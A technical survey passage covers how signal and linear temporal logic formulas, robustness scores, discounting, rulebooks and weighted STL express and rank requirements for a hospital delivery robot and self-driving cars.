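Chen and colleagues state that plain STL can't express such requirements. This claim is too strong for the sampled signals they use, because a formula can list the combinations of samples that would satisfy the requirement. For "at least 10 of 20 samples", the obvious list has 184,756 entries. The voltage rule's window has 600,000 steps when the signal is sampled every tenth of a millisecond, so the new operator is needed in practice.

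Total noise is harder to state, since loud seconds should count for more than quiet ones. Plain STL cannot express a limit on the total even for two samples. Suppose the noise level is the only signal, and the sum of the two readings must not exceed 10. A formula can compare each reading only with a finite number of fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are the whole numbers, every comparison has the same result for the pairs (4.2, 5.3) and (4.8, 5.9), so the formula is either true for both or false for both, even though the first pair adds up to 9.5 and the second to 10.7. Finer thresholds would still fail to separate some other pairs, because they divide the possible pairs into rectangles, and the slanted line where the sum equals 10 cuts through some of them.

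"Return to the starting temperature" fails for the same reason. The pairs in which the second reading equals the first also form a slanted line, and allowing a half-degree difference widens the line into a band. If the thermometer shows only 61 different values, a formula can list them all. If the starting temperature is known beforehand, a formula can use it as a threshold.

#### An added signal for the total

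The usual repair for noise is to compute the total outside the formula and supply it as another signal. Let N be the noise made in the quiet corridor so far:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (units per second) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| In the quiet corridor | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| N, total so far | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If the limit is 9, the formula is G(N ≤ 9), and the run violates it at second 4, the quietest second. Any STL tool can handle this formula, but the person who builds the model must decide how to calculate N. Decibels are logarithmic, so the software must convert them to sound energy before adding them. The total must also reset at some point, perhaps each evening. For a limit on "any one hour", the software must also subtract the noise made more than an hour ago. A planner must predict how each movement will change N, and if it searches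 a finite map, dividing N into 100 levels can make that map 100 times larger.

None of these choices appears in G(N ≤ 9), so two hospitals could approve the same formula and get different rules. A program that learns formulas from recordings also needs the recordings to include N, because it can't reconstruct the total from thresholds on the noise level.

#### A freeze operator for earlier values

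A freeze operator stores the current value of a signal so that the formula can refer to it later. Let T be the temperature of the sample box. The formula

G(pickup → x.F≤10(deliver ∧ |T − x| ≤ 0.5))

stores the temperature in x at each pickup and requires a delivery within ten minutes at which the temperature is within half a degree of the stored value.

Carapelle, Feng and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL over ω-Data Words* that this ability to store values adds expressive power. They compare logic that has the freeze operator with a version of metric temporal logic whose windows limit how much a measured value changes, instead of how much time passes. That version can express "on some later day the temperature will be the same as today", but not "at least three days from now, the temperature will be the same as today", which takes only a short formula with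 the freeze operator. But adding a freeze operator to LTL makes satisfiability undecidable, even when the only permitted comparison is whether two values are equal.

An added signal can replace the freeze operator in simple cases. The software stores the temperature at pickup as T₀, and the formula compares T − T₀ with half a degree. If the robot carries three samples collected at different times, the software must store three values and match each to the right delivery. The freeze operator stores a separate value for each pickup automatically.

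### Choosing a repair

Unrolling, or writing out the count inside an ordinary formula, is best when the limit is small and fixed. The formula for "at most three trips" is readable, every LTL tool accepts it, and it contains the whole rule. With a limit of around ten, a person checking the formula will probably start to miscount the brackets.

For larger limits, and for quantities such as noise or energy, it is usually better to add a counter or signal to the state. A counter for "at most fifty trips" needs only the values 0 to 51, because all counts above fifty can share the value 51. A comparison without a natural limit also needs only finitely many counter values if runs have a maximum length. For example, if a shift never has more than 80 deliveries, two counters that go up to 80 are enough to check what share arrived on time. The counter's definition, including when it resets, should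 stay next to the formula, and the staff should see both.

A richer logic is worth using when no such maximum exists or when the rule must be readable from the formula alone. The undecidability results don't prevent a program from checking a finished recording against a majority, a sum or a stored value, because that takes only counting, adding and comparing. They matter when a program has to plan, or prove something about every possible run. For those tasks, LTL% suits a quota that applies at the end of a shift, and the branching-time logic of Boker and colleagues suits a budget that must hold throughout.

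## Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

Adding counters, signals or richer operators changes which runs a formula accepts. The formula still only accepts or rejects each run, so it cannot rank the accepted runs, as "the sooner the better" requires.

A list of formulas can grade runs more finely than a single formula can. With the ten formulas F≤1 deliver, F≤2 deliver and so on up to F≤10 deliver, a program can score a run by counting how many it satisfies. That is probably enough for a ten-minute deadline with delays in whole minutes. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor and colleagues object that any such list divides the future into finitely many zones, although the change from "near" to "far" is gradual. They and several other groups instead let the logic give each run a number.

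### The margin that STL measures

The robustness score of STL goes back to Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, who defined it for metric temporal logic, and to Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- d ≥ 0.25 scores d − 0.25.
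- ¬φ scores the negative of φ's score.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- G φ scores the lowest value that φ has in the time window, and F φ the highest.
- For φ U ψ, the program takes each moment in the window and finds the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then. The largest of these results is the score.

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, a negative score means it doesn't, and a score of zero is inconclusive. Researchers have since proposed many variants of this score, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the original is still the most common in testing and monitoring.

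In an example with two deliveries of ten samples each, the robot in run A is 2.0 m from the nearest person in nine samples and 0.30 m in one, perhaps because a visitor stepped out of a doorway. In run B, it follows someone down the corridor at 0.35 m throughout. The robustness score for G(d ≥ 0.25) is the smallest margin in the run, which is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. Run B therefore scores higher, although the average distance is 1.83 m in A and 0.35 m in B, and most visitors would probably choose A.

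The minimum is still useful because it is a lower bound on the disturbance a run can tolerate before the verdict changes, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) explain in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*. Run B obeyed the rule even if the distance sensor was wrong by up to 9 cm in every sample, whereas in run A an error of 6 cm in a single sample could hide a violation. B is therefore the better run for an engineer worried about the sensor, though not for a hospital worried about its visitors.

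The bound can also be loose. No disturbance can make (d ≥ 0.25) ∨ ¬(d ≥ 0.25) false, yet at a distance of 0.26 m its score is only 0.01. Two formulas that accept the same runs can therefore give them different scores, so rewriting a formula to make it more readable may change what a planner does.

The minimum also causes difficulty for planners, because one bad moment fixes the score. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must leave its lane to get round a broken-down vehicle. A path that then returns to the lane gets the same lane-keeping score as one that never does, if both stray equally far. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring only the part of the run still to come. In simulation, the robot performed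 better with this score than with ordinary robustness.

### Time to spare and mixed units

Ordinary robustness does not capture a preference for finishing sooner. If the signal for "deliver" is 1 at a delivery and −1 otherwise, F≤10 deliver scores 1 whether the sample arrives after two minutes or nine. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) make the same criticism in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, using the example of an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Opening after 1 millisecond is better than opening after 9.99, but the STL formula does not distinguish between them.

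Donzé and Maler's second measure, time robustness, fills this gap. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) describes it as the amount by which events could shift in time without changing the verdict. If "delivered" stays true once the sample has arrived, the robot that arrives at minute 2 scores 8, because it could arrive eight minutes later and still meet the deadline. The robot that arrives at minute 9 scores 1.

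But time robustness does not measure distance. When Halder and colleagues had a simulated car maximise one version of it, the car drove off the road to let an ambulance pass and never came back. They propose a measure that adds the size of a violation to its duration, with an adjustable weight that sets the relative importance of the two.

Combining the two in an ordinary formula exposes another problem. Let r be the time left before the deadline when the sample arrives, and score G(d ≥ 0.25) ∧ r ≥ 0. The "and" takes the minimum of a distance and a time:

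| | Distance margin | Time to spare | Score in metres and seconds | Score in centimetres and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run P | 0.10 m | 300 s | 0.10 | 5 |
| Run Q | 0.20 m | 6 s | 0.20 | 0.1 |

Q wins in metres and seconds, and P wins in centimetres and minutes. Nothing about the robot has changed.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a robot's position must exceed 5 and its battery level must exceed 30. At position 6, the score is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. Mehdipour and colleagues consider it essential to scale each signal by its range first. If positions run from 0 to 10 and battery levels from 0 to 100, the position margin becomes 0.1, and any battery level below 40 now lowers the score. But somebody has to choose the ranges. On a track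 100 units long, the same robot's position margin would shrink to 0.01, and battery levels from 31 to 100 would again make no difference to the score. Halder and colleagues set such ranges by hand for most of their twelve driving rules. WSTL, the weighted version that Karagulle and colleagues study, makes the exchange rate explicit by multiplying parts of the score by adjustable weights.

### Averages instead of the minimum

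The obvious way to handle runs A and B is to average. Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with the mean over the window, partly because a mean is much easier to optimise. Run A then scores 1.58 and run B scores 0.10, so A ranks above B, as visitors would want.

The drawback appears in a run C, with nine samples at 2.0 m and one at 0.10 m. This run breaks the rule, but its mean margin is 1.56, so it scores well above B. A positive score no longer proves that the run satisfies the formula, so Lindemann and Dimarogonas have to add separate constraints to their controller to make sure that it does.

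Mehdipour and colleagues designed their average to keep the sign right. If every sample meets the requirement, the program adds 1 to each scaled margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. If any sample fails, the program averages the failures and counts every other sample as zero. The last column below assumes that distances range from 0 to 4 m, which divides each margin by four:

| Run | Distances | Minimum | Mean | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
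|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 2.0 m, one at 0.30 m | 0.05 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| B | ten at 0.35 m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| C | nine at 2.0 m, one at 0.10 m | −0.15 | 1.56 | −0.004 |

The order is now A, B, C, and C has a negative score. That score is very close to zero, however, and gets closer as the run gets longer, because the program divides the one failure by the number of samples. A planner that trades this score against fuel or time could produce a run with a brief close pass because the penalty is so small.

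Averaging also changes what "eventually" rewards. The ordinary score uses only the best moment, so a plan that touches the target region for one sample scores as well as a plan that stays there. Mehdipour and colleagues average over the window instead, which favours long visits. In their test, a simulated robot had to visit two regions while random noise disturbed its controls. Plans that maximised a smoothed version of ordinary robustness failed in 58% of the simulations, compared with 41% for plans that maximised the new score. The lower failure rate is an advantage, but a delivery robot that maximised the new score for being at the laboratory would stay at the hatch longer than it needed to. A mean also ignores order, so a visit that lasts one sample earns the same at minute 2 as at minute 9, although Mehdipour and colleagues interpret their score as rewarding early arrival.

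Akazaki and Hasuo's "averaged eventually" rewards early arrival by taking the best value so far at each moment in the window and averaging those values. With a ten-minute window and a signal that switches from −1 to 1 on delivery, a delivery at minute 2 earns 0.8, because the signal is positive for 80% of the window, and a delivery at minute 9 earns 0.1. The logic keeps a separate negative score for the time before delivery, which is −0.2 for the minute-2 delivery and −0.9 for the minute-9 delivery. Adding the two scores would give the minute-9 delivery −0.8, which would wrongly indicate that it missed the deadline.

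The same operator can state a different preference. The formula "deliver within five minutes, or else averaged-eventually deliver between minutes 5 and 10" gives full marks for delivery up to minute 5 and a falling score after that, such as 0.6 at minute 7. Staff who say "the sooner the better" may well mean this if nobody in the laboratory looks at a sample in the first five minutes. Akazaki and Hasuo built the logic to help software search for inputs that make a car component fail. On some of their test problems the finer scores made the search several times faster, and on others they let it find failures it had missed with plain STL.

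Many averaging scores also average across different requirements, which can understate a violation and hide which requirement caused it. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a run violates one requirement by 100 and meets another by 0.1, and one published averaging measure scores the pair at −50.

### Quality functions

STL scores come from measured signals. LTL propositions are only true or false, so a graded version of LTL needs another source for its scores. Robust LTL, which *A Science of CPS Robustness* outlines, has five truth values, one for true and four for different degrees of false. In *Formalizing and Reasoning about Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman allow any value between 0 and 1, and whoever writes the formula supplies the functions that calculate it.

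In their logic, LTL[ℱ], a proposition is worth 1 if true and 0 if false. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and the temporal operators follow the same pattern as in STL. The set ℱ then adds functions such as multiplication by a constant, or a weighted average that gives its first argument the weight λ and its second the weight 1 − λ. With the weight ¾, written as a subscript, one of their examples is

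G(req → (grant ⊕¾ X grant))

A request scores 1 if the grant comes immediately and lasts two steps. It scores ¾ if an immediate grant lasts one step, and ¼ if the grant arrives one step late. "Always" takes the minimum score, so a day with 99 perfect responses and one that is a step late scores ¼.

A second example addresses a familiar problem in temporal logic, which is that "every request gets a grant" is true of a day without requests. Adding the condition ¬(¾ · G ¬req) to the formula caps the value of such a day at ¼.

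Almagor and colleagues prove that a formula of length n can take at most 2ⁿ different values. The condition that its value is at least v can therefore be written as an LTL formula, although that formula may be exponentially longer. For instance, the request formula has a value of at least ¾ exactly when G(req → grant) holds. Quality functions therefore express no yes-or-no requirements that LTL can't. They let a single formula rank runs, and checking or planning with it takes roughly the same resources as for LTL.

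For a delivery with a deadline this is already sufficient. With one state per minute, the formula

deliver ∨ 0.9 · X(deliver ∨ 0.9 · X(deliver ∨ …))

with ten "next" operators takes off a tenth of the remaining value for every minute of delay and gives nothing after the tenth.

### Discounting

Discounted LTL does the same without the nesting and without a last step. It adds versions of "until" and "eventually" that multiply a value by η(i) if it arises i steps from now, where η is any function that keeps falling towards 0. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, an immediate delivery is worth 1, a delivery at step 5 is worth 0.59 and a delivery at step 10 is worth 0.35. At step 30 it is still worth 0.04, so discounting alone sets no deadline. The staff's full request needs both parts:

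G(pickup → (F≤10 deliver ∧ F₀.₉ deliver))

Here F₀.₉ is the discounted "eventually", and F≤10 abbreviates ten nested "next" operators. The value is 0 if any delivery is late, and otherwise 0.9 to the power of the longest delay. This formula comes closer to "within ten minutes, the sooner the better" than any so far, but only the slowest delivery counts, so a shift with delays of two, two and nine minutes has the same value, 0.39, as one with three nine-minute delays.

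Almagor and colleagues prove that, with exponential discounting, checking whether every run of a system scores at least a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. This is no harder than the check for ordinary LTL, even though a discounted formula can take infinitely many values. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) call the reason an event horizon, a step after which events can no longer affect whether a run meets the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and each step of delay multiplies the score by 0.9, a delivery at step 7 scores only 0.48, so there is no need to check beyond step 6.

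Adding an averaging operator causes undecidability even with a single discounting function. Averaging lets a formula compare two delays of any length. For example, with equal weights, F₀.₉ a ⊕ ¬F₀.₉ b has a value of at least ½ exactly when a comes no later than b.

Planning is still possible in a weaker form. Nakagawa and Hasuo give an algorithm that finds a run within any chosen margin of the best possible value, even when the formula contains averages. The margin is needed because a best run may not exist. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver, with no discounting for delay, but should stay on its charger as long as possible. Leaving one step later always raises the score, but the score drops to 0 if the robot never leaves.

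### Where the numbers come from

"Quality is a rather subjective issue", Almagor and colleagues remark when they introduce their quality functions, and the logic leaves the subjective part to whoever writes the formula. For a single delivery the choice hardly matters, because every falling function puts the same delays in the same order. It starts to matter when a score combines two wishes. Nakagawa and Hasuo write a 50-50 compromise between reaching one event soon and putting off another as the average of a discounted "eventually" and a discounted "always not". Let the first event be the delivery and the second a low battery:

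| | Delivery | Battery low | Value with 0.9 per step | Value with 0.8 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | step 5 | step 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Slow route | step 10 | step 30 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The robot takes the slow route if the discount is 0.9 and the fast one if it is 0.8. Nurses could say which route they prefer, but hardly anyone could say whether a minute's delay should lower the score by 10% or 20%.

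STL's margins come from measurements, but a margin in metres need not reflect how much people care. Increasing a distance from 0.30 m to 0.80 m makes a large difference to a visitor and increasing it from 5.0 m to 5.5 m makes none, yet both add half a metre to the margin. In an example from Halder and colleagues, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h is practically the same offence, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. They sort violations into bands and treat all violations within a band as equal. The score can then reflect people's judgement of severity, provided that someone who knows that judgement sets the bands.

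Maximising a margin can also turn a limit into a goal. The staff asked for at least 0.25 m, and more where that adds little time. A planner that maximises the robustness of G(d ≥ 0.25) keeps the robot as far from people as it can, and may send it through the basement to do so. Replacing d with the smaller of d and 1 m would stop the score from rising once the robot is 1 m away. The new formula accepts exactly the same runs, so someone who checks only which runs it accepts would not notice the change.

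## Ranking runs when goals compete

Capping the distance at 1 m stops a planner from seeking more clearance than anyone asked for, but it doesn't specify how much longer a route can reasonably take to gain an extra half metre. Suppose the robot's usual route takes three minutes and passes a visitor at 0.30 m. On a quiet day, it can swing wider by taking ten seconds longer. When the hall is full, the only wider route is a detour through the basement.

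| Run | Delivery time | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3:00 | 0.30 m |
| Wide | 3:10 | 0.80 m |
| Detour | 8:00 | 0.80 m |

Staff who want more distance "where that adds little time" would rank Wide above Direct and Direct above Detour. All three runs meet the deadline and keep 0.25 m away, so they all satisfy the formulas for those two rules.

### Hard rules and strict priorities

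The simplest scheme treats the formulas as hard rules and minimises a cost among the runs that obey them. If the cost is delivery time, this captures "within ten minutes, the sooner the better" exactly, but it ranks Direct above Wide. If the cost depends only on distance, with more distance being better, Detour ranks above Direct. A cost that combines the two and treats an extra metre as worth 60 seconds puts the runs in the staff's order, as does any other value between 20 and 600 seconds per metre.

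No such rate applies to the rules themselves. A delivery at 10:01 has failed, even if the robot stayed two metres from everyone and the run that arrived at 9:59 squeezed past a visitor at 0.26 m. If a trolley blocks the hall so that no run obeys every rule, the planner returns no plan.

Minimum-violation planning deals with the blocked hall. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the general form, in which breaking a rule carries a penalty and the planner minimises the penalties. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), the penalty depends on how much of a run one must delete for the rest to obey the rule. The planner compares runs lexicographically, so the most important rule decides and the next one matters only if there is a tie.

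Strict priorities don't produce the staff's ranking either. Putting delivery time first gives the order Direct, Wide, Detour, and putting distance first gives Wide, Detour, Direct.

They also let tiny differences decide the ranking. Halder and colleagues compare two runs whose violations of a higher and a lower rule are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first run wins because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, even though it violates the lower rule far more. Sorting violations into bands, as they do, helps. If the hospital treats all delivery times within the same minute as equal, Direct and Wide tie on time, so distance decides between them and the ranking matches the staff's. But the problem remains at the edges of the bands, where a run at 3:59 still beats one at 4:01 no matter how close the first comes to people.

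Bands also make planning easier, because they allow a single score to represent strict priorities. The usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule, adding each result as a constraint on the next. Without bands, no single score can in general reproduce strict priorities over continuous quantities. Suppose delivery time comes first and distance second. For every possible delivery time, a run that keeps its distance must score higher than an equally fast run that doesn't, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different delivery times can't overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every delivery time would need its own fraction. There are more possible delivery times than fractions, so no such score exists.

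With bands, there are only finitely many cases. In one example from Halder and colleagues, collisions have two levels, lack of progress has seven, and lane violations have four. The score 28 × collision + 4 × progress + lane reproduces the priorities because the progress and lane terms add up to at most 27.

### Rulebooks

With a strict order, someone has to rank every pair of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose a looser structure, the rulebook, which they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule assigns a run a number that is zero if the run complies and grows with the violation. A speed rule might measure how long the car was above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking reduces the violation even when the car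 can't avoid a crash. A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

In one of their examples, a car comes to an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or leave the lane by a shorter or a longer path. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and path length the lowest, and the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance from the obstacle. Stopping is therefore worst, and the shorter path outside the lane beats the longer one. Squeezing past is incomparable with either path outside the lane, so the developers can choose. If they later rank lane keeping above clearance, squeezing past becomes the best option.

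The hospital could use the same structure at night, when a robot with a blocked route must either pass close to a nurse or cut through the quiet corridor. If the staff have no view on which is worse, the rulebook can leave the two options unranked.

A rulebook can set a rate for trading one rule off against another only if the two have equal rank. Censi and colleagues let the developer merge two such rules into a weighted sum, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) equates weighted methods with equal rank and lexicographic methods with a total order of priority. If the hospital gives lateness and closeness equal rank and merges them, a delivery at 10:01 can beat one at 9:59, which is impossible if lateness ranks higher. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the largest violation within each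 group of equal rules rather than a sum, so several small violations can count for less than one large one.

Priorities can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example that an ambulance on duty may rank making progress above the rules of the road. Its algorithm starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of groups of rules, each time choosing the swap that best matches people's preferences between recorded runs. An algorithm like this can learn that time ranks above distance, but not that it should do so only when improving distance by half a metre would add more than a minute.

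### Weighted signal temporal logic

Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) uses weights in the formula to set how much each goal counts against the others. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) introduced it as an extension of STL that attaches a positive weight to each part of a formula and each moment in a time window. In the version that Karagulle and colleagues study, the score is computed like ordinary robustness, except that each part's score is multiplied by its weight before taking the smallest or largest. For example, the score of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of w₁ times φ's score and w₂ times ψ's score. In G φ and F φ, each moment in the window has its own weight. In φ U ψ, each possible moment for ψ has two weights, one for ψ's score at that moment and one for φ's lowest score up to then.

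In the hospital example, an "and" can join the distance margin above 0.25 m with the seconds to spare before the ten-minute deadline. With a weight of 4,000 on metres and 1 on seconds, Direct scores min(200, 420) = 200, Wide scores min(2,200, 410) = 410 and Detour scores min(2,200, 120) = 120. These scores rank Wide first, Direct second and Detour third, as the staff do. Any weight on distance between 2,400 and 8,200 gives this order, but no strict priority could produce it.

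A rule's weight is easy to misread as its importance. A larger weight makes a rule matter less when a run satisfies it and more when a run violates it. For example, raising the weight on distance to 10,000 lifts Direct's score to 420, so it overtakes Wide. Distance matters less here because "and" uses the smaller product of weight and margin, and the large weight keeps the distance product from being the smaller one. When a run violates a rule, a larger weight makes the negative score more negative and so more likely to determine the result.

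#### Why violations stay at the bottom

No choice of weights can rank a violating run above a satisfying one. Multiplying a score by a positive weight doesn't change its sign, so the smallest of several weighted scores is still positive exactly when all the scores are, and the largest is positive exactly when at least one is. Applying this at each step from the basic comparisons up to the whole formula shows that the final score has the same sign as in plain STL. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) relies on this property to let a car adapt to its user without scoring an unsafe run above a safe one.

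The guarantee covers everything in the formula, even rules that have little to do with safety. If the formula contains the ten-minute deadline, the considerate delivery at 10:01 scores below the one that squeezed past a visitor and arrived at 9:59. Staff who would accept the later delivery have to loosen the deadline in the formula, perhaps to twelve minutes, and use the weights to discourage lateness before then. Runs that score exactly zero tie whatever the weights are.

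### Which rankings the weights can produce

Karagulle and colleagues test researchers' assumption that WSTL's weights can represent whatever ranking a person has in mind. They call a formula *rank-realizable* over a set of runs if, for every possible ranking of those runs without ties, some choice of weights produces it. A formula's *rank-capacity* is the size of the largest set of runs over which it is rank-realizable.

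Their first example is the formula (x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) with four runs, each reduced to one pair of values:

| Run | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Suppose x is the distance margin and y is the time to spare, both in suitable units. Run 1 then has a very wide margin but barely finishes on time, run 4 is very fast but has a very small margin, and the other two runs are compromises.

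A run's score is the smaller of w₁x and w₂y. Scaling both weights equally doesn't change the ranking, so only the ratio of w₂ to w₁ matters. When the ratio is tiny, w₂y is always the smaller product and the runs rank 4, 3, 2, 1. As the ratio grows, each of the six pairs of runs changes places once, until the order is 1, 2, 3, 4. The weights can therefore produce at most seven of the 24 possible rankings.

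Karagulle and colleagues report seven rankings. These exact values give six, because runs 2 and 3 swap places when the weights are equal, and so do runs 1 and 4. Changing run 4 from (1/8, 8) to (1/10, 8) separates the two swaps and gives the seventh ranking.

The missing rankings include all those that place both extreme runs above both compromises. Run 1 scores at most w₂/8, while run 2 scores the smaller of 2w₁ and w₂/2. Since w₂/8 is less than w₂/2, run 1 can beat run 2 only if w₂/8 is greater than 2w₁, which means w₂ is more than 16 times w₁. By the same reasoning, run 4 beats run 3 only if w₁ is more than 16 times w₂. No weights satisfy both conditions, so WSTL can't represent the preferences of a head nurse who would rather the robot either finish the job or stay well out of the way than compromise.

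A weighted sum, w₁x + w₂y, has the opposite gap. It ranks run 2 above run 1 only if w₂ is more than 16 times w₁, and run 3 above run 4 only if w₁ is more than 16 times w₂. These conditions conflict, so it can never rank both compromises above their alternatives.

#### Repeating the formula

The formula φ ∨ φ accepts the same runs as φ, but its two copies of φ can have different weights, which makes all 24 rankings possible. One way to assign the weights uses four numbers, δ₁ to δ₄, between ¼ and 1. In the first copy, x has weight 8δ₁ and y has weight ½δ₂. In the second, x has weight ½δ₃ and y has weight 8δ₄. The weights on the "or" stay at 1.

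The "or" takes the larger of the two copies' scores. For runs 1 and 2 this is always the second copy's score, which is δ₄ for run 1 and δ₃ for run 2. For runs 3 and 4 it is always the first copy's score, which is δ₂ for run 3 and δ₁ for run 4. Each run's score can therefore be set separately. Setting δ₁ = 0.8, δ₂ = 0.6, δ₃ = 0.7 and δ₄ = 0.9 gives runs 1 to 4 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which matches the head nurse's preferences.

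Joining φ to itself by "and" adds as many weights as joining it by "or" but no new rankings, because the smallest of the four products is still the smaller of some multiple of x and some multiple of y. For (x ≥ 0) ∨ (y ≥ 0), Karagulle and colleagues found a rank-capacity of two, which stays at two when the formula is repeated with "or" but rises to four when it is repeated with "and". They have no general rule for which repetitions help. Simplifying φ ∨ φ to φ for readability leaves every yes-or-no verdict unchanged but removes at least 17 rankings that the learner could otherwise represent.

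#### The navigation test

Checking every ranking quickly becomes impractical as runs are added, since twelve runs can be ranked in 479,001,600 ways. Karagulle and colleagues therefore look for a certificate, which is a set of weights that gives every run a score of 1, with a different measurement (one comparison in the formula at one moment) deciding each run's score. If such weights exist, every ranking is possible, because a small change to the weight of one run's deciding measurement raises or lowers that run's score without changing the others.

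They applied this to a simulated robot that has to visit one of two regions within ten seconds, reach a third within the next ten and stay there, and avoid an unsafe zone throughout. The program found no certificate for a set of twelve successful runs. This doesn't prove that some ranking is missing, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The program probably failed to find a certificate because several runs were nearly identical, which makes them hard to score independently.

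The same formula has a rank-capacity of at least 45. The program that established this bound could choose the runs as well as the weights, and 45 runs was the most it could handle within an hour. It ignored the robot's dynamics when choosing the runs, so a real robot may not be able to produce them. The two results are compatible, because a high rank-capacity means only that *some* large set of runs allows every ranking. Someone with a particular set of recordings will learn more from testing those recordings than from the formula's rank-capacity.

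### Learning weights from comparisons

Few nurses could come up with a weight such as 4,000 per metre, but most could say which of two runs they prefer. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) starts with an expert's STL formula and searches for the weights that put as many of the compared pairs of runs as possible in the preferred order.

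Nested operators multiply their weights together, which makes an exact search difficult. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums that a standard solver can handle. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so for each run the program first removes the parts of the formula whose score has a different sign from the whole formula's score. Those parts can't affect the result, whatever the weights are.

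In their first experiment, which used the same navigation task, they generated ten runs from random weights and compared them in five pairs. They then learned weights from the original five preferences, from the same preferences with one flipped, and from all five reversed. The three sets of weights led to visibly different routes. The method therefore responds to a single changed preference, although five comparisons can't show whether a person would be happy with the route.

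The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza, with the finishing order in place of a person's ranking. The formula joined five requirements by "and": laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned its weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and then ranked the cars in the 2025 race. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in the correct order, and random search means the best of 10,000 random sets of weights, averaged over many repetitions:

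| | Training races | 2025 race | Random search, 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 92.9 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| All cars | 85.3 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| All cars, formula without lap times | 90.2 | 64.7 | 78.9 |

The careful optimisation fitted past races better than random search did, but was no better at predicting the new race for finishers. Without lap times (last row), the weights fitted the past races even more closely but predicted the new one much less accurately. A good fit to the comparisons already collected is therefore weak evidence that the formula contains the right requirements.

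Some comparisons have no effect on the weights. If a nurse prefers the considerate delivery at 10:01 to the close pass at 9:59, and the formula includes the deadline, no choice of weights can reproduce that preference. The program counts the pair as an error and fits the weights to the other comparisons.

### Goals that nobody has ranked

Any set of weights gives every pair of runs either a ranking or a tie. But people sometimes can't rank two outcomes, either because they lack information or because the outcomes have no common measure. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) introduced the *preference automaton* for such cases in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*. Their later paper, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024), shows how to build one from LTLf formulas and a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs incomparable.

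Their smallest example has three goals: "eventually a", "eventually b" and "neither a nor b". The person prefers the first goal to the other two but doesn't rank those two against each other. In the hospital, "a" could mean that the sample reaches the laboratory and "b" that it reaches the front desk. If the sample doesn't reach the laboratory, the staff can't say whether it should be left at the desk or kept in the robot's cool box.

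Each goal has an ordinary automaton with two states, which records whether the relevant event has happened yet. Running the three automata side by side gives four combinations that can occur:

| What has happened so far | Goals satisfied if the run ends here | Most preferred of these |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | Neither |
| Desk only | F desk | F desk |
| Laboratory only | F lab | F lab |
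| Both | F lab and F desk | F lab |

The last two combinations have the same most preferred goal, so they form one class. In the automaton, two arrows lead to this better class, one from "nothing" and one from "desk only". No arrow connects "nothing" and "desk only". To compare two runs, a program feeds both through the automaton and checks which classes they end in.

A run can have several most preferred goals if they are incomparable with one another. Run x is then at least as good as run y if each of x's most preferred goals is at least as good as one of y's.

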